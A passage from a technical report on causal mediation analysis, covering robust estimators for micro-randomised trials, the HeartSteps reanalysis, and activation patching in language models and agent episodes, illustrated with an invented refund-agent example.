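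To see the correction at work, suppose a careless analyst leaves the urgency state out of μ_t. The model then predicts a refund rate of 0.52 for every episode with a note, so the plug-in estimate of θ^{10} is 0.52 and the total indirect effect appears to be zero. The weighted errors correct this:

- high state: 0.4 × 0.5 × (0.60 − 0.52) = 0.016
- low state: 0.1 × 8 × (0.20 − 0.52) = −0.256

The sum is −0.24, and 0.52 − 0.24 = 0.28.

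The estimate is also correct if q_t is wrong but μ_t is right. If the analyst leaves the state out of q_t, every episode with a note gets a weight of 2. But the errors Y − μ_t average zero within each state, so the weights don't change the estimate, which is still 0.28. If the analyst leaves the state out of both models, the correction is 2 × 0.4 × 0.08 − 2 × 0.1 × 0.32 = 0. The estimate stays at 0.52, and the analyst wrongly concludes that none of the note's effect goes through the state.

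Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser tested these properties on 1,000 simulated datasets of 600 people each, with one model wrong at a time. These are the average errors in the estimated natural direct effect:

| Deliberate mistake | Plug-in | Weighting | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.005 |
| Outcome model | −0.500 | 0.000 | 0.004 |
| Mediator model | 0.038 | −0.054 | 0.003 |
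| Treatment model | 0.003 | 0.059 | 0.004 |

The outcome model's only error was omitting the interaction between treatment and mediator, which is easy to leave out. An analyst who left it out of a model of the refund agent would miss that a high state has twice the effect when there is a note.

The choice of estimator can matter with real data too. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser reanalysed the job-search trial from the start of this report, with participants' confidence in their job search as the mediator. Plugging in gave an estimated indirect effect on depressive symptoms of −0.016, weighting gave −0.075 and the combination gave −0.007. The standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.05, so chance could explain the differences, but an analyst who used only weighting might have reported a much larger effect.

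### Why only two models matter in a randomised experiment

In a micro-randomised experiment, the harness logs p_t, so nobody has to estimate it. This also makes ν_t and η_t(a) harmless. If we collect the terms with ν_t in the formula for φ_t^{10}, we get

ν_t × (1 − 1(A_t = 0)/p_t(0))

With a fair coin, the bracket is 1 for episodes with a note and −1 for episodes without one, so any prediction made from the history alone cancels on average, however inaccurate it is. The same argument applies to η_t(a). Making these two models more accurate reduces the noise, but setting both to zero introduces no bias.

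That leaves q_t and μ_t, and the estimate converges to the right value if either is correct. Qian also proves that when both are slightly wrong, which is more realistic, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so two errors of about 10% produce a bias of about 1%. For valid confidence intervals, this product must shrink faster than 1/√n as the number of episodes n grows. It does if each error shrinks a little faster than n^{−1/4}, a rate at which halving the error takes sixteen times as many episodes. Many machine-learning methods can achieve this under mild conditions. In Qian's first simulation, however, the intervals fully reached their nominal 95% coverage only when the errors shrank at about n^{−0.4}, so with moderate samples, the models may need to be more accurate than the theory suggests.

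The second simulation imitated a 30-turn trial with known probabilities and with effects that depended on the history in complicated ways. Qian set η_t and ν_t to zero throughout and varied the other two models.

| q_t | μ_t | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Approximately right | Moderately wrong | Good |
| Severely wrong | Moderately wrong | Slightly too wide intervals |
| Approximately right | Severely wrong | Good |
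| Severely wrong | Severely wrong | Poor |

The second row is encouraging because the estimator did reasonably well even though both key models were wrong. But the moderately wrong μ_t still included the mediator and a current covariate. In the last row, both models used only the turn number, which is the same mistake as leaving the urgency state out of both refund models. The estimator can therefore work reasonably well when both models are imperfect, but not when both omit the state.

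*Quadruply robust methods for causal mediation analysis* (Qi and Zhang, 2026) adds another combination of correct models under which the estimate is right. This helps when the treatment probabilities are unknown. In a randomised experiment they are known, so a correct weight for the state is already sufficient. The new combination also requires that weight, so it offers no extra protection against bias there.

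### Cross-fitting

A flexible model μ_t can exactly reproduce every recorded score in the episodes used to fit it. The errors Y − μ_t are then all zero and the weighted correction disappears, even though the model may predict new episodes badly.

Cross-fitting prevents this. The analyst divides the episodes into, say, five groups, fits the models on four of them and computes the contributions φ_t for the fifth. After repeating this for each group, they average all the contributions. No episode's score then influences the predictions for that episode, and every episode still counts towards the estimate.

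The groups must contain whole episodes, because all turns in an episode share a final score. If the experiment ran the same ticket several times, it is safer to keep all its runs in one group. Cross-fitting matters less for simple models. In simulations for *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian fitted smooth curves to two covariates and found no substantial difference with or without cross-fitting. *MediPFN* (2026) avoids refitting by giving the other groups' data to a pretrained network as context.

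### Adding a second turn

Suppose the experimenter also tosses a fair coin to decide whether to include a second note. As before, we assume for simplicity that the second urgency state doesn't depend on the first turn. The refund rates below are averages over episodes with and without the first note.

| Second note (A_2) | Second state (M_2) | Probability of this state, given A_2 | Mean of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
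| 0 | 0 (low) | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 (high) | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 (low) | 0.4 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1 (high) | 0.6 | 0.50 |

These are the rates behind the second-turn averages used earlier, θ_2^{11} = 0.42 and θ_2^{00} = 0.24, which give a total effect of 0.18. To split it, we also need

θ_2^{10} = 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.38

The total indirect effect is then 0.42 − 0.38 = 0.04, and the natural direct effect is 0.38 − 0.24 = 0.14. The direct effect is the same as at turn 1, but the indirect effect has fallen from 0.24 to 0.04. The second note changes the state less than the first did, so the weights are more even, at about 1.33 for a high state and 3 for a low one. The 500 episodes with a second note therefore have an effective sample size of about 429.

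With 40 turns, an analyst would normally summarise the effects as an average or a trend. Qian's estimating function does this. The analyst chooses a list of features of the turn number, f(t), and a weight for each turn, ω(t). The coefficients β for the indirect effect are those that make the following expression average zero over episodes:

Σ_t ω(t) × (φ_t^{11} − φ_t^{10} − f(t)·β) × f(t)

where f(t)·β is each feature times its coefficient, added up. Coefficients α for the direct effect come from the same equation with φ_t^{10} − φ_t^{00} in place of φ_t^{11} − φ_t^{10}. This amounts to fitting a line or curve to the contributions. Turns at which the harness couldn't intervene contribute zero effect.

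If f(t) = 1 and both turns count equally, the indirect and direct effects in the refund example are both 0.14. With f(t) = (1, t − 1), the direct effect stays at 0.14, but the indirect effect starts at 0.24 and falls by 0.20 per turn, so it has almost disappeared by turn 2, at 0.04. Because an average hides this change, it makes sense to look at the trend before reporting one.

The R package MRTAnalysis implements the method. According to its guide, *mrt mediated causal effect on distal outcome*, the package uses a table with one row per participant and turn, and lets analysts supply predictions from their own models. Using their own models would suit agent transcripts, which standard regression formulas can't process. The package assumes a continuous outcome, and Qian leaves yes-or-no outcomes to future work. The formulas above still work for differences between refund rates, because a refund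 rate is the mean of a yes-or-no outcome.

### Why weights explode over many turns

Weighting works much less well for effects of whole sequences. To estimate the refund rate with notes at every turn and the states of a conversation without notes, the analyst has to multiply the weights from all turns. An episode with three low states in a row would get a weight of 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 if every turn resembled the first.

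If the turns are independent, the average squared weight also multiplies across turns. For a single turn, it is 6.5 in the first table and about 2.33 in the second. Dividing 1,000 episodes by a table's value once for each turn gives a rough effective sample size for that table.

| Turns | Every turn like turn 1 | Every turn like turn 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 154 | 429 |
| 2 | 24 | 184 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 34 |
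| 10 | 0.000007 | 0.2 |

A value below 1 means the data contain almost no information about the effect, and the estimate will usually depend on one or two episodes. Even with the milder weights, 1,000 episodes are too few for ten turns.

The same thing happens when researchers train language models on text from an older version of the model. Each text gets a weight that is a product of probability ratios, one for every token. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems with answers up to ten updates old. They capped the weights at 8, which reduces variance but introduces bias, yet the effective sample size still collapsed, a few answers dominated training, and accuracy fell sharply. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) also finds that differences compound across tokens, and treats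 a mild bias as the lesser problem. An analyst who reweighted an agent's replies to look like replies from another condition would have the same difficulty within a single turn.

An excursion effect changes only one turn, so estimating it doesn't require multiplying weights across turns. The recorded notes at the other turns already follow the behaviour policy and need no reweighting. The effective sample size for turn 2 is 429 whether the episode has two turns or forty, provided all the episodes reach turn 2. A long episode can still make the estimate less precise, since events at other turns add noise to the final score. Qian warns that comparisons with policies very different from the one in the trial could make the weights unstable again.

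Regression can also estimate interventional effects for whole sequences. Díaz and colleagues start at the last turn and work backwards, using each regression's predictions as the outcome in the regression for the preceding turn. But their formula sums over every possible sequence of states, and the method works only for states with a limited number of categories. With two possible states at each of ten turns, there are 1,024 sequences. Other estimators pool the turns by assuming that the same state leads to the same kind of future whenever it occurs, which may be false for agents.

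### The HeartSteps analysis

Qian applied the excursion method to 37 participants in the HeartSteps trial. The analysis covers the 175 decision points of the first five weeks, about 80% of which were eligible. At each eligible point, the app sent an activity suggestion with probability 0.6. The outcome was average daily steps in week 6. The table shows the estimated effects of a single suggestion, with 95% intervals.

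| | Through steps in the next 30 minutes | By all other routes |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all decision points | 25 (−3 to 53) | 31.8 (−110 to 174) |
| At the first decision point, assuming a linear trend | 73 (26 to 120) | 208 (−124 to 539) |
| Change per decision point | −0.6 (−1.0 to −0.1) | −2.0 (−5.0 to 0.9) |

The text of the 2025 preprint gives the average direct effect as 72 steps, but its table gives 31.8 with a standard error of 72.4. The table is almost certainly right, because 31.8 is the centre of the reported interval, and a line that starts at 208 and falls by 2.0 per decision point averages about 34. The 72 is probably the standard error, copied by mistake.

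The average indirect effect is just short of statistical significance, and the direct effect could be large in either direction. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, Qian estimated the total effect at 69 steps (−107 to 245), so the trial doesn't show that suggestions had any average effect on step counts in week 6. The indirect effect is easier to estimate because a suggestion changes the next half hour's steps only slightly. Each episode therefore has nearly the same weight in φ_t^{11} and φ_t^{10}, and most of the noise cancels when we subtract them.

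The evidence is better for the early suggestions, whose indirect effect was clearly positive and then declined. Qian also fitted a flexible curve, in which the direct effect peaked at around 400 steps near the 25th decision point and then fell quickly. The indirect effect stayed fairly level until about the 100th. The share of the effect that went through immediate steps therefore grew mainly because the direct effect shrank.

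There are two reasons for caution. There are only 37 outcomes, although the app made thousands of random assignments. The fitted models also accounted for each person's history using only their steps in the previous 30 minutes and whether they were at home or work. A generally active person will walk more both in the half hour after a suggestion and in week 6, and these two variables capture only part of how active someone is. The estimated indirect effect could therefore be too high.

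### Long transcripts and large states

For an agent, H_t may be a transcript of tens of thousands of words. The analyst has to reduce it to variables a model can use, such as the customer's anger, the size of the refund and the number of failed tool calls. If these variables omit a common cause of the state and the outcome, neither cross-fitting nor multiple robustness can correct the resulting bias.

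Of the two models that matter, μ_t is probably harder to estimate for agent episodes, because it has to predict the end of an episode from an early turn, with many random events in between. If M_t is a single probe score, q_t is easier, because the analyst already knows the probability of a note and only has to estimate how that probability changes given the score.

This advantage disappears if M_t is a whole layer with thousands of activations, because a good classifier could then predict almost perfectly whether the prompt contains a note. Suppose a fair coin decides which episodes get a note. An episode with a note and a predicted probability of 0.99 gets a weight of about 0.02. A rare episode that has a note but whose activations look as if it had none, with a predicted probability of 0.01, gets a weight of 198. A more accurate q_t makes the weights more extreme because the activations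 in the two groups of episodes overlap little. A weaker classifier would give less extreme but incorrect weights.

Statisticians usually reduce the number of dimensions. *Causal Mediation Analysis with High-Dimensional Surrogates* (2026) replaces a large set of measurements with a few estimated factors and fits the mediation models to those factors, with cross-fitting. Qi and Zhang keep the measurements but use models in which only a few matter, and their intervals remain valid even if some of these models are wrong. Either approach could work for activations, but both make strong assumptions. A few factors may describe most of the variation in a layer and still miss a small change that determines whether the agent issues a refund. If the information is spread thinly across thousands of activations, a model that uses only a few will miss much of it.

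## Activation patching as a measurement of indirect effects

The estimators in the last section had to infer θ^{10}, the mean score when the note stays but the urgency state reverts, because no recorded episode shows that combination. A researcher who can write to the model's activations can create it by running the model on a ticket with the note and, partway through the computation, overwriting the urgency state with the one saved from a run without the note.

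### One patching experiment, step by step

Suppose the mediator is the output of a single attention head, and the score depends only on the next token. The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe would go like this for one ticket:

1. Prepare two prompts that differ only in the thing under study, such as one with the urgent note and one with a neutral note. The notes should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one prompt has a counterpart in the other.
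2. Run the model on the neutral prompt and save the head's output at every token.
3. Run the model on the urgent prompt and record the score.
4. Run the urgent prompt again, but replace the head's output with the saved values and let the later layers compute the rest as usual.
5. Compare the new score with the one from step 3.

Researchers often repeat the last two steps for every head in the model to find out which ones matter.

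The usual score is a logit difference. A language model computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, then converts the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For the support agent, the score could be the logit of the token that starts a refund minus the logit of the token that starts a refusal. The table shows invented results for one ticket, and its probabilities assume the model chooses only between these two tokens.

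| Prompt | Source of the head's output | In symbols | Logit difference | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral run | Y(0) | −3.0 | 0.05 |
| Urgent | Urgent run | Y(1) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Urgent | Neutral run | Y(1, M(0)) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| Neutral | Urgent run | Y(0, M(1)) | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The third row shows **noising**, which puts an untreated activation into a treated run. The score falls from 1.0 to −1.5, so this ticket's total indirect effect is 2.5. The fourth row shows **denoising**, which puts a treated activation into an untreated run. The score rises from −3.0 to −2.0, so the pure indirect effect is 1.0. The interaction term for this ticket is the difference between the two effects, 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Averaged over many tickets, noising measures θ^{11} − θ^{10} and denoising measures θ^{01} − θ^{00}.

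By convention, the "clean" prompt produces the behaviour under study and the "corrupted" prompt does not, so the clean prompt here is the one with the urgent note. The choice of which prompt to call the treatment is also a convention. Swapping the treatment and control labels turns the total indirect effect into the pure indirect effect with the opposite sign, and leaves the interaction unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the corruption as the treatment, so its "natural indirect effect" is a noising result that also fits Pearl's definition.

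Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues brought this framework to language models in *Investigating Gender Bias in Language Models Using Causal Mediation Analysis* (2020). They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". The ratio was 0.14 for this prompt and 13.1 after they changed "nurse" to "man", an increase of about 9,260%. To measure how much of such a change went through one neuron (a single number in a layer's activations), they kept the nurse prompt and gave the neuron the value it had with "man". This is denoising, so they measured the pure indirect effect. Noising has since become the default, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out, but many researchers call the result of either method the natural indirect effect.

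### What patching gains

A language model nearly allows Robins and Greenland's crossover trial without carryover, because running the model does not change its weights and nothing from one run carries into the next. In a longer version of their paper, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), Vig and colleagues note that they can therefore observe the same sentence under any intervention. If the software also adds numbers in a fixed order, Y(a, M(b)) can be calculated directly.

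Activation patching removes the need for cross-world independence. In the first refund example, randomising notes and states could only show that θ^{10} lies between 0 and 0.40. Patching would give its value, because each ticket gets its own untreated state. It would also give the right answer in the example with unrecorded deadlines, where the mediation formula fails.

Hidden common causes of the state and the score do not confound the effect, because both runs use the same ticket. Earlier layers feed both the patched component and the routes around it, which makes them recanting witnesses. Such a variable needs two values, and the two runs supply both. The mediator can also be a whole layer.

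All of this applies to a score that the model computes in one pass. If the score is whether the customer eventually gets a refund, the episode has to continue after the patch, so chance and the customer's replies affect the score again.

### What the answer depends on

A patching result applies only to the pair of inputs, or set of pairs, being compared. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This finds components that deal with the difference between the two people, but not components that recognise the answer should be a country, because both prompts require one. Similarly, patching between an urgent and a neutral note shows nothing about how the model processes notes in general.

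The wording of a task can change which components matter. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied how GPT-2 small chooses between singular and plural verbs. For each of 1,000 sentences, they used a fast approximation to patching to identify the most important connections between components. The sentences fell into two groups according to their template, and the two groups shared almost no important connections, so an average over both templates would not describe either one.

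Some researchers corrupt a prompt by adding random noise to the vectors that represent its key words. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared this method with replacing the words with similar ones, using factual recall in GPT-2 XL. The peak effect of the feed-forward layers was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words, because noise can give the model inputs unlike any it normally processes.

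The result depends as much on which component is patched. Vig and colleagues note that patching all neurons at once reproduces the total effect by definition and leaves a direct effect of zero. Complete records of an agent's states produce the same artefact. Late components can also look more important than they are. When a researcher denoises a component in a late layer, its saved output already reflects what the earlier layers did with the clean prompt, so the patch can restore the behaviour even if those layers did most of the computation. Path patching helps to separate these contributions by letting a change in one component reach only one chosen later component.

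The result also depends on the score. In the table above, the total indirect effect is 63% of the total effect in logits and 80% in probabilities, while the pure indirect effect is 25% in logits and 11% in probabilities. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences, partly because probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer. In one of their tests, they found both such components using the logit difference but only one using probability. A likely reason is that a probability close to zero cannot fall much further.

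### Why the two directions disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show where the interaction comes from in a transformer. An attention head adds its output to a residual stream that also contains everything from earlier layers and the outputs of the other heads in the same layer. They call these other contributions the head's bypass. A patch changes what the head adds but leaves the bypass as it was, and the later layers receive only the sum.

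Let z be that sum and Ψ(z) the score that the later layers compute from it. Let z_0 be its value for the untreated prompt, δ_M the change in the head's output when the prompt changes, and δ_B the change in the bypass. The four runs are then

- Y(0) = Ψ(z_0)
- Y(0, M(1)) = Ψ(z_0 + δ_M)
- Y(1, M(0)) = Ψ(z_0 + δ_B)
- Y(1) = Ψ(z_0 + δ_M + δ_B)

and the interaction term, as before, is

INT = Y(1) − Y(0, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) + Y(0)

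Suppose z is a single number, with Ψ(z) = z², z_0 = 0, δ_M = 2 and δ_B = 3. The four scores are 0, 4, 9 and 25, so the interaction is 25 − 4 − 9 + 0 = 12. Denoising gives 4 and noising gives 25 − 9 = 16. If Ψ were a straight line, denoising and noising would give the same result, because moving z by 2 would have the same effect from any starting point.

For a real network, the corresponding result is

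INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average Hessian of Ψ over the parallelogram that has the four values of z as its corners. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how the slope in one direction changes as z moves in another. In the example, the second derivative is 2 everywhere, and 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (the largest curvature in the parallelogram)

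The interaction is therefore small if the prompt change barely moves the head or its bypass, or if the later layers are close to linear between the four runs. It is exactly zero if the effects of the two changes add. The bound is more useful for explaining the interaction's size than for estimating it, because finding a transformer's largest curvature is hard, while computing the interaction directly takes only four runs.

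The measurements fit this account. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the patched output of six heads gradually from its clean to its corrupted value, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance. They also examined 129 small transformers whose weights a compiler had set to run known programs. In 99 of them, the interaction was practically zero for every component and input. Researchers use such compiled models to test patching methods, so a method can do well on these tests and still work poorly on a trained model.

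### How much the disagreement matters

For each task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads by average total indirect effect and by average pure indirect effect, then computed the correlation between the two rankings.

| Task | How the corrupted prompt differs | GPT-2 small | Lowest reported for a larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a singular or plural verb | One word | 0.996 | |
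| Indirect object, names exchanged | Which name occurs twice | 0.919 | |
| Gender bias | A word that indicates gender | 0.603 | |
| Naming a later year | The starting year ends in 01 | 0.513 | 0.10 (GPT-2 XL) |
| Indirect object, new names | All names, with none repeated | 0.509 | 0.15 (GPT-2 medium) |

The rankings of attention heads mostly agree when the prompts are very similar, but can be almost unrelated when the prompts are less similar. Some of this disagreement may be among heads that hardly matter, because the correlation between rankings gives every head equal weight, but the top-ranked heads change too.

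In the indirect-object task, the model continues a text such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is "Mary". The score is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated name. In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, partly by disabling whole groups of heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head on 1,000 prompt pairs in which the corrupted prompt uses new names and repeats none of them. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

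| Head | Role | Pure indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Copies the right name | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
| L9H6 | Copies the right name | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| L8H6 | Steers other heads away from the repeated name | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
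| L10H7 | Favours the wrong name | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

A researcher who used only noising would rank L9H9 twelfth and conclude that L9H6 harms performance. One who used only denoising would dismiss L8H6, which has the largest total indirect effect.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain such differences with logic gates. In an AND gate, a behaviour needs both a component and its bypass to be in their treated state, so removing either one breaks it and restoring only one does nothing. The total indirect effect is 1, the pure indirect effect is 0 and the interaction is +1. Pearl's patient, who recovered only with both the drug and aspirin, is an example. In an OR gate, either one is enough, so the total indirect effect is 0, the pure indirect effect is 1 and the interaction is −1.

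L5H5 fits the first pattern well because it helps detect a repeated name, which is of little use in a prompt where no name is repeated. L9H9 looks like the second pattern, since the circuit contains backup heads that can also copy the right name. However, disabling the main copying heads made almost no difference to the importance of three of the four backup heads that most resemble them. If the backups took over whenever the main heads failed, they should have become more important. A negative interaction therefore shows that a head matters less when the rest of the model has the clean prompt, but not which other components are responsible.

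The effects also vary a lot across prompts. The 95% interval for L9H9's average pure indirect effect is only ±0.073, but for 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of this effect across prompts is larger than its average. Even a precisely estimated average can therefore be a poor guide to what a head does on a particular prompt.

### Patching several components together

Suppose a researcher noises two components, A and B, at once. Let Y(∅) be the score with no patch and Y(A, B) the score with both patches. Then

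Y(∅) − Y(A, B) = [Y(∅) − Y(A)] + [Y(∅) − Y(B)] + X(A, B)

where X(A, B) = Y(A) + Y(B) − Y(A, B) − Y(∅)

The two brackets are the total indirect effects of A and B, and X is their cross-interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove the general version, which has one such term for every subset of two or more components. Since each total indirect effect is itself a pure effect plus an interaction, the joint effect of a set of components is

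the sum of their pure effects + the sum of their interactions + all cross-interactions

For 26 heads, there are about 67 million cross-interactions, so nobody can measure them all.

For example, in the task of naming a later year, disabling one early feed-forward layer lowered the score by 0.374, and disabling the next lowered it by 0.517. Disabling both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891, so each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other. Testing them one at a time therefore understates their combined effect.

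Noising only the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the score by 4.75, more than the 3.68 from noising all 144 heads. Noising the circuit alone also lowered the score more in 860 of the 1,000 individual prompt pairs. Noising the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact and raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also noised. The difference between these two effects, −2.52, is the cross-interaction between the 118 heads and the circuit. A figure for how much these heads contribute therefore means little unless it is reported with the state of the circuit.

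Vig and colleagues had already observed both small and large departures from additivity. For attention heads in five versions of GPT-2, the sum of the individual indirect effects was within about 11% of their joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 XL, the sum was 2.9 and the joint effect was 225.2. They also found that the direct and indirect effects through attention heads added up to roughly the total effect. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute this last result to the prompts, which differed by only one pronoun.

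If single scores don't predict joint effects, researchers have to search for the most influential set of heads. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, compared three search methods on tests of gender bias. The first takes the heads with the largest individual effects. The second, a greedy search, repeatedly adds the head that most increases the joint effect. The third, their own, gives each head an adjustable degree of patching and optimizes all the degrees together by gradient descent. When choosing 10% of the heads in GPT-2 medium, the methods reached effects of 0.191, 0.208 and 0.203, respectively. The greedy search took almost six hours to reach 40% of the heads, while the gradient method took less than two minutes. In the more recent Llama-3.2-1B, the heads with the largest individual effects had a joint effect of 0.279 on one dataset,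 compared with 0.752 for the set found by the gradient method.

### From components to turns

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove their theorem for components within one run of a network and do not discuss agents. But the proof uses only the score for each possible set of patches, so the theorem should also hold when the patches replace an agent's states at different turns, as long as Y is the average score over the agent's random choices. This is an inference, and none of the experiments above tests it.

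In the earlier example with two notes, the chance of a wrong refund was a product of numbers from the two turns' tables, divided by 0.33. With both notes, 66.2% of tickets end in a wrong refund. Reverting the first urgency state would prevent 30.5 wrong refunds per hundred tickets, and reverting the second would prevent 6.3. Reverting both would prevent 33.9, which is less than the sum of the separate effects, 36.8, so the cross-interaction is −2.9.

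The joint indirect effect of two turns can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. If the agent issues a refund whenever its urgency state is high at either turn, and the notes make it high at both, reverting one state changes nothing, but reverting both prevents the refund. Each turn's total indirect effect is therefore zero, while their joint effect is the entire effect of the notes. A researcher who patched one turn at a time would wrongly conclude that the urgency state doesn't matter.

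Turns may well interact more strongly than attention heads. The bound based on distance and curvature assumes that the score changes smoothly with the activations, but at temperature 0, a tiny change in the activations can switch one token and so change the rest of the episode. With random sampling, the average score changes smoothly, though perhaps very steeply. An episode with 40 turns has 780 pairs of turns, so measuring every pair takes a lot of compute. A faster check is to patch all the turns together once and compare the result with the sum of the single-turn effects.

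### What the two traditions could learn from each other

| | Usual practice in interpretability | Usual practice in statistics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A behaviour, and a search for the components behind it | A defined effect in a defined population |
| Mediators | Hundreds or thousands of candidates | A few, chosen in advance |
| Y(a, M(b)) | Computed for each pair of inputs | Estimated as an average, under assumptions |
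| Assumptions | Mostly implicit in the choice of prompts and score | Listed and defended |
| Uncertainty | Seldom reported | Standard errors or intervals |

Interpretability researchers could start by defining the effect, since a term like "normalised logit difference" can mean different things. Zhang and Nanda divide the change in the score by the difference between the two unpatched runs, so 100% means the patch fully restored the behaviour. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) divides it by the score of the normal run alone. For the noising result in the ticket table, the first rule would give 2.5/4.0, or 63%, and the second would give 2.5/1.0, or 250%. Both rules are valid, but readers need to know the formula to interpret the number. They also need to know whether an "indirect effect" came from noising or denoising. Since one extra patched run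 gives the other, it seems best to report both.

The second thing to borrow is a measure of uncertainty. Méloux and colleagues computed exact patching effects for the connections in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the average. With a popular fast approximation, it was often larger than the average. They also repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of each dataset. Averaged over three models and three tasks, two such circuits shared only 56% of their combined connections. They tentatively suggest 80% as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. Some instability may be harmless, since circuits can differ in minor connections and agree on the important ones, but readers can't tell whether it is from a single circuit reported without a measure of stability.

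When a researcher searches 144 heads for the one with the largest effect, part of that head's lead is probably due to chance, so the researcher should measure its effect again on new prompts. For agents, those prompts should be a random sample of logged histories at the turn in question, each with and without the note. The average effect then describes the same population as the randomised experiment, whereas an average over prompts written from a template would not.

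Statisticians could benefit from activation patching because it lets them compute what they normally have to assume. The four runs show how the interaction varies from ticket to ticket, whereas a trial gives at most its average. Researchers can also test what a mediator represents by copying its value between quite different inputs. *Latent Concept Disentanglement* does this with Gemma-2-27B, a Google model. One prompt asked for the telephone code of the country where a university is located, and another asked for the capital of the country where a city is located. The researchers copied the output of two attention heads from the first prompt into the second. In more than 40% of cases, the model's top answer became the capital of the university's country. This is good evidence that the two heads carry the identity of the country, which an indirect effect alone would not have shown. *The Quest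 for the Right Mediator* (2024), a survey that classifies interpretability research by the kind of mediator it uses, calls for standard evaluations to compare mediators.

A researcher could also check the two approaches against each other by taking the tickets from a randomised experiment, using the agent's next action as the score, and estimating θ^{10} twice, once with the mediation formula and once by patching the same state. If the estimates differ by more than chance would explain, either the formula's assumptions fail or the patch puts the model into a condition it never reaches on its own.

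## Patching or editing one turn and running the episode forward

After patching a turn or editing a message or tool result, the researcher can either keep the text that originally followed or let the agent and its environment generate new text.

### Keeping the later text or generating it again

In the two-turn refund episode, the agent's promise leads the customer to demand the money. Suppose we revert the urgency state at turn 1 and look at the probability of a refund at turn 2. The numbers are invented.

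| Urgency state at turn 1 | Text between the change and the decision | Probability of a refund |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | As recorded | 0.60 |
| Reverted | As recorded, with the promise and the demand | 0.55 |
| Reverted | Generated afresh, averaged over many runs | 0.30 |

If we keep the text, reverting the state lowers the probability by 5 points. This is what the turn-1 activations contribute directly to the later decision when the words stay the same. If we generate the text afresh, the drop is 30 points, because the agent makes fewer promises and customers make fewer demands. Let X be the text between the change and the decision, and X(1) the text recorded with the note. The two effects are

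- text kept: E[Y(1, M_1(1), X(1))] − E[Y(1, M_1(0), X(1))]
- text regenerated: E[Y(1, M_1(1))] − E[Y(1, M_1(0))], where X follows from whatever happened at turn 1

Measuring the total indirect excursion effect of turn 1 requires running the episode forward. Keeping the whole transcript would make any effect on the final score zero, because the transcript already contains the refund. A researcher who keeps the text has to score something the model computes from it, such as the probability of the next action.

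*Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)* (Chang, 2026) describes drawbacks of both options for long chains of reasoning. If the researcher keeps the original text after an edit, the model might never have written that text. If the model writes new text, it often diverges so much that it is hard to compare with the original. Chang keeps the text and makes a very small change to the computation, blocking attention to one earlier chunk of 16 tokens at eight points where the model is uncertain or its predictions shift. On 355 of 500 maths problems, these interventions had stronger effects at the chosen points than at matched random ones. But information from the chunk can still arrive through other tokens that have already absorbed it, so the method measures only part of the chunk's influence.

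Regenerating the play can lead to a different conclusion than keeping the recorded history fixed. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tested language models in ten-round, two-player games, with or without an exchange of short messages before each move. In complete games, messages lowered Granite 3.3 8B's rate of switching moves between rounds by 73.5 percentage points. Deleting only the latest message from the recorded histories changed the expected switching rate by less than one point. The two comparisons also differ in how many messages they remove, so regenerating the play doesn't explain the whole gap. Lorè and colleagues think Granite's effect probably builds up over the rounds, which an analysis that keeps the history fixed can't detect.

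### Whether a patch survives to the next turn

A patch can affect later turns through the words the agent writes and through stored activations. For every token, each layer of a transformer computes two vectors, called a key and a value, that attention heads use when processing later tokens. The software stores these vectors to avoid recomputing them. A patch to the residual stream at layer 20 changes the keys and values of the patched tokens in the layers above, and the changed vectors remain in storage. A patch after the last layer changes no keys or values, so it can act only through the next token.

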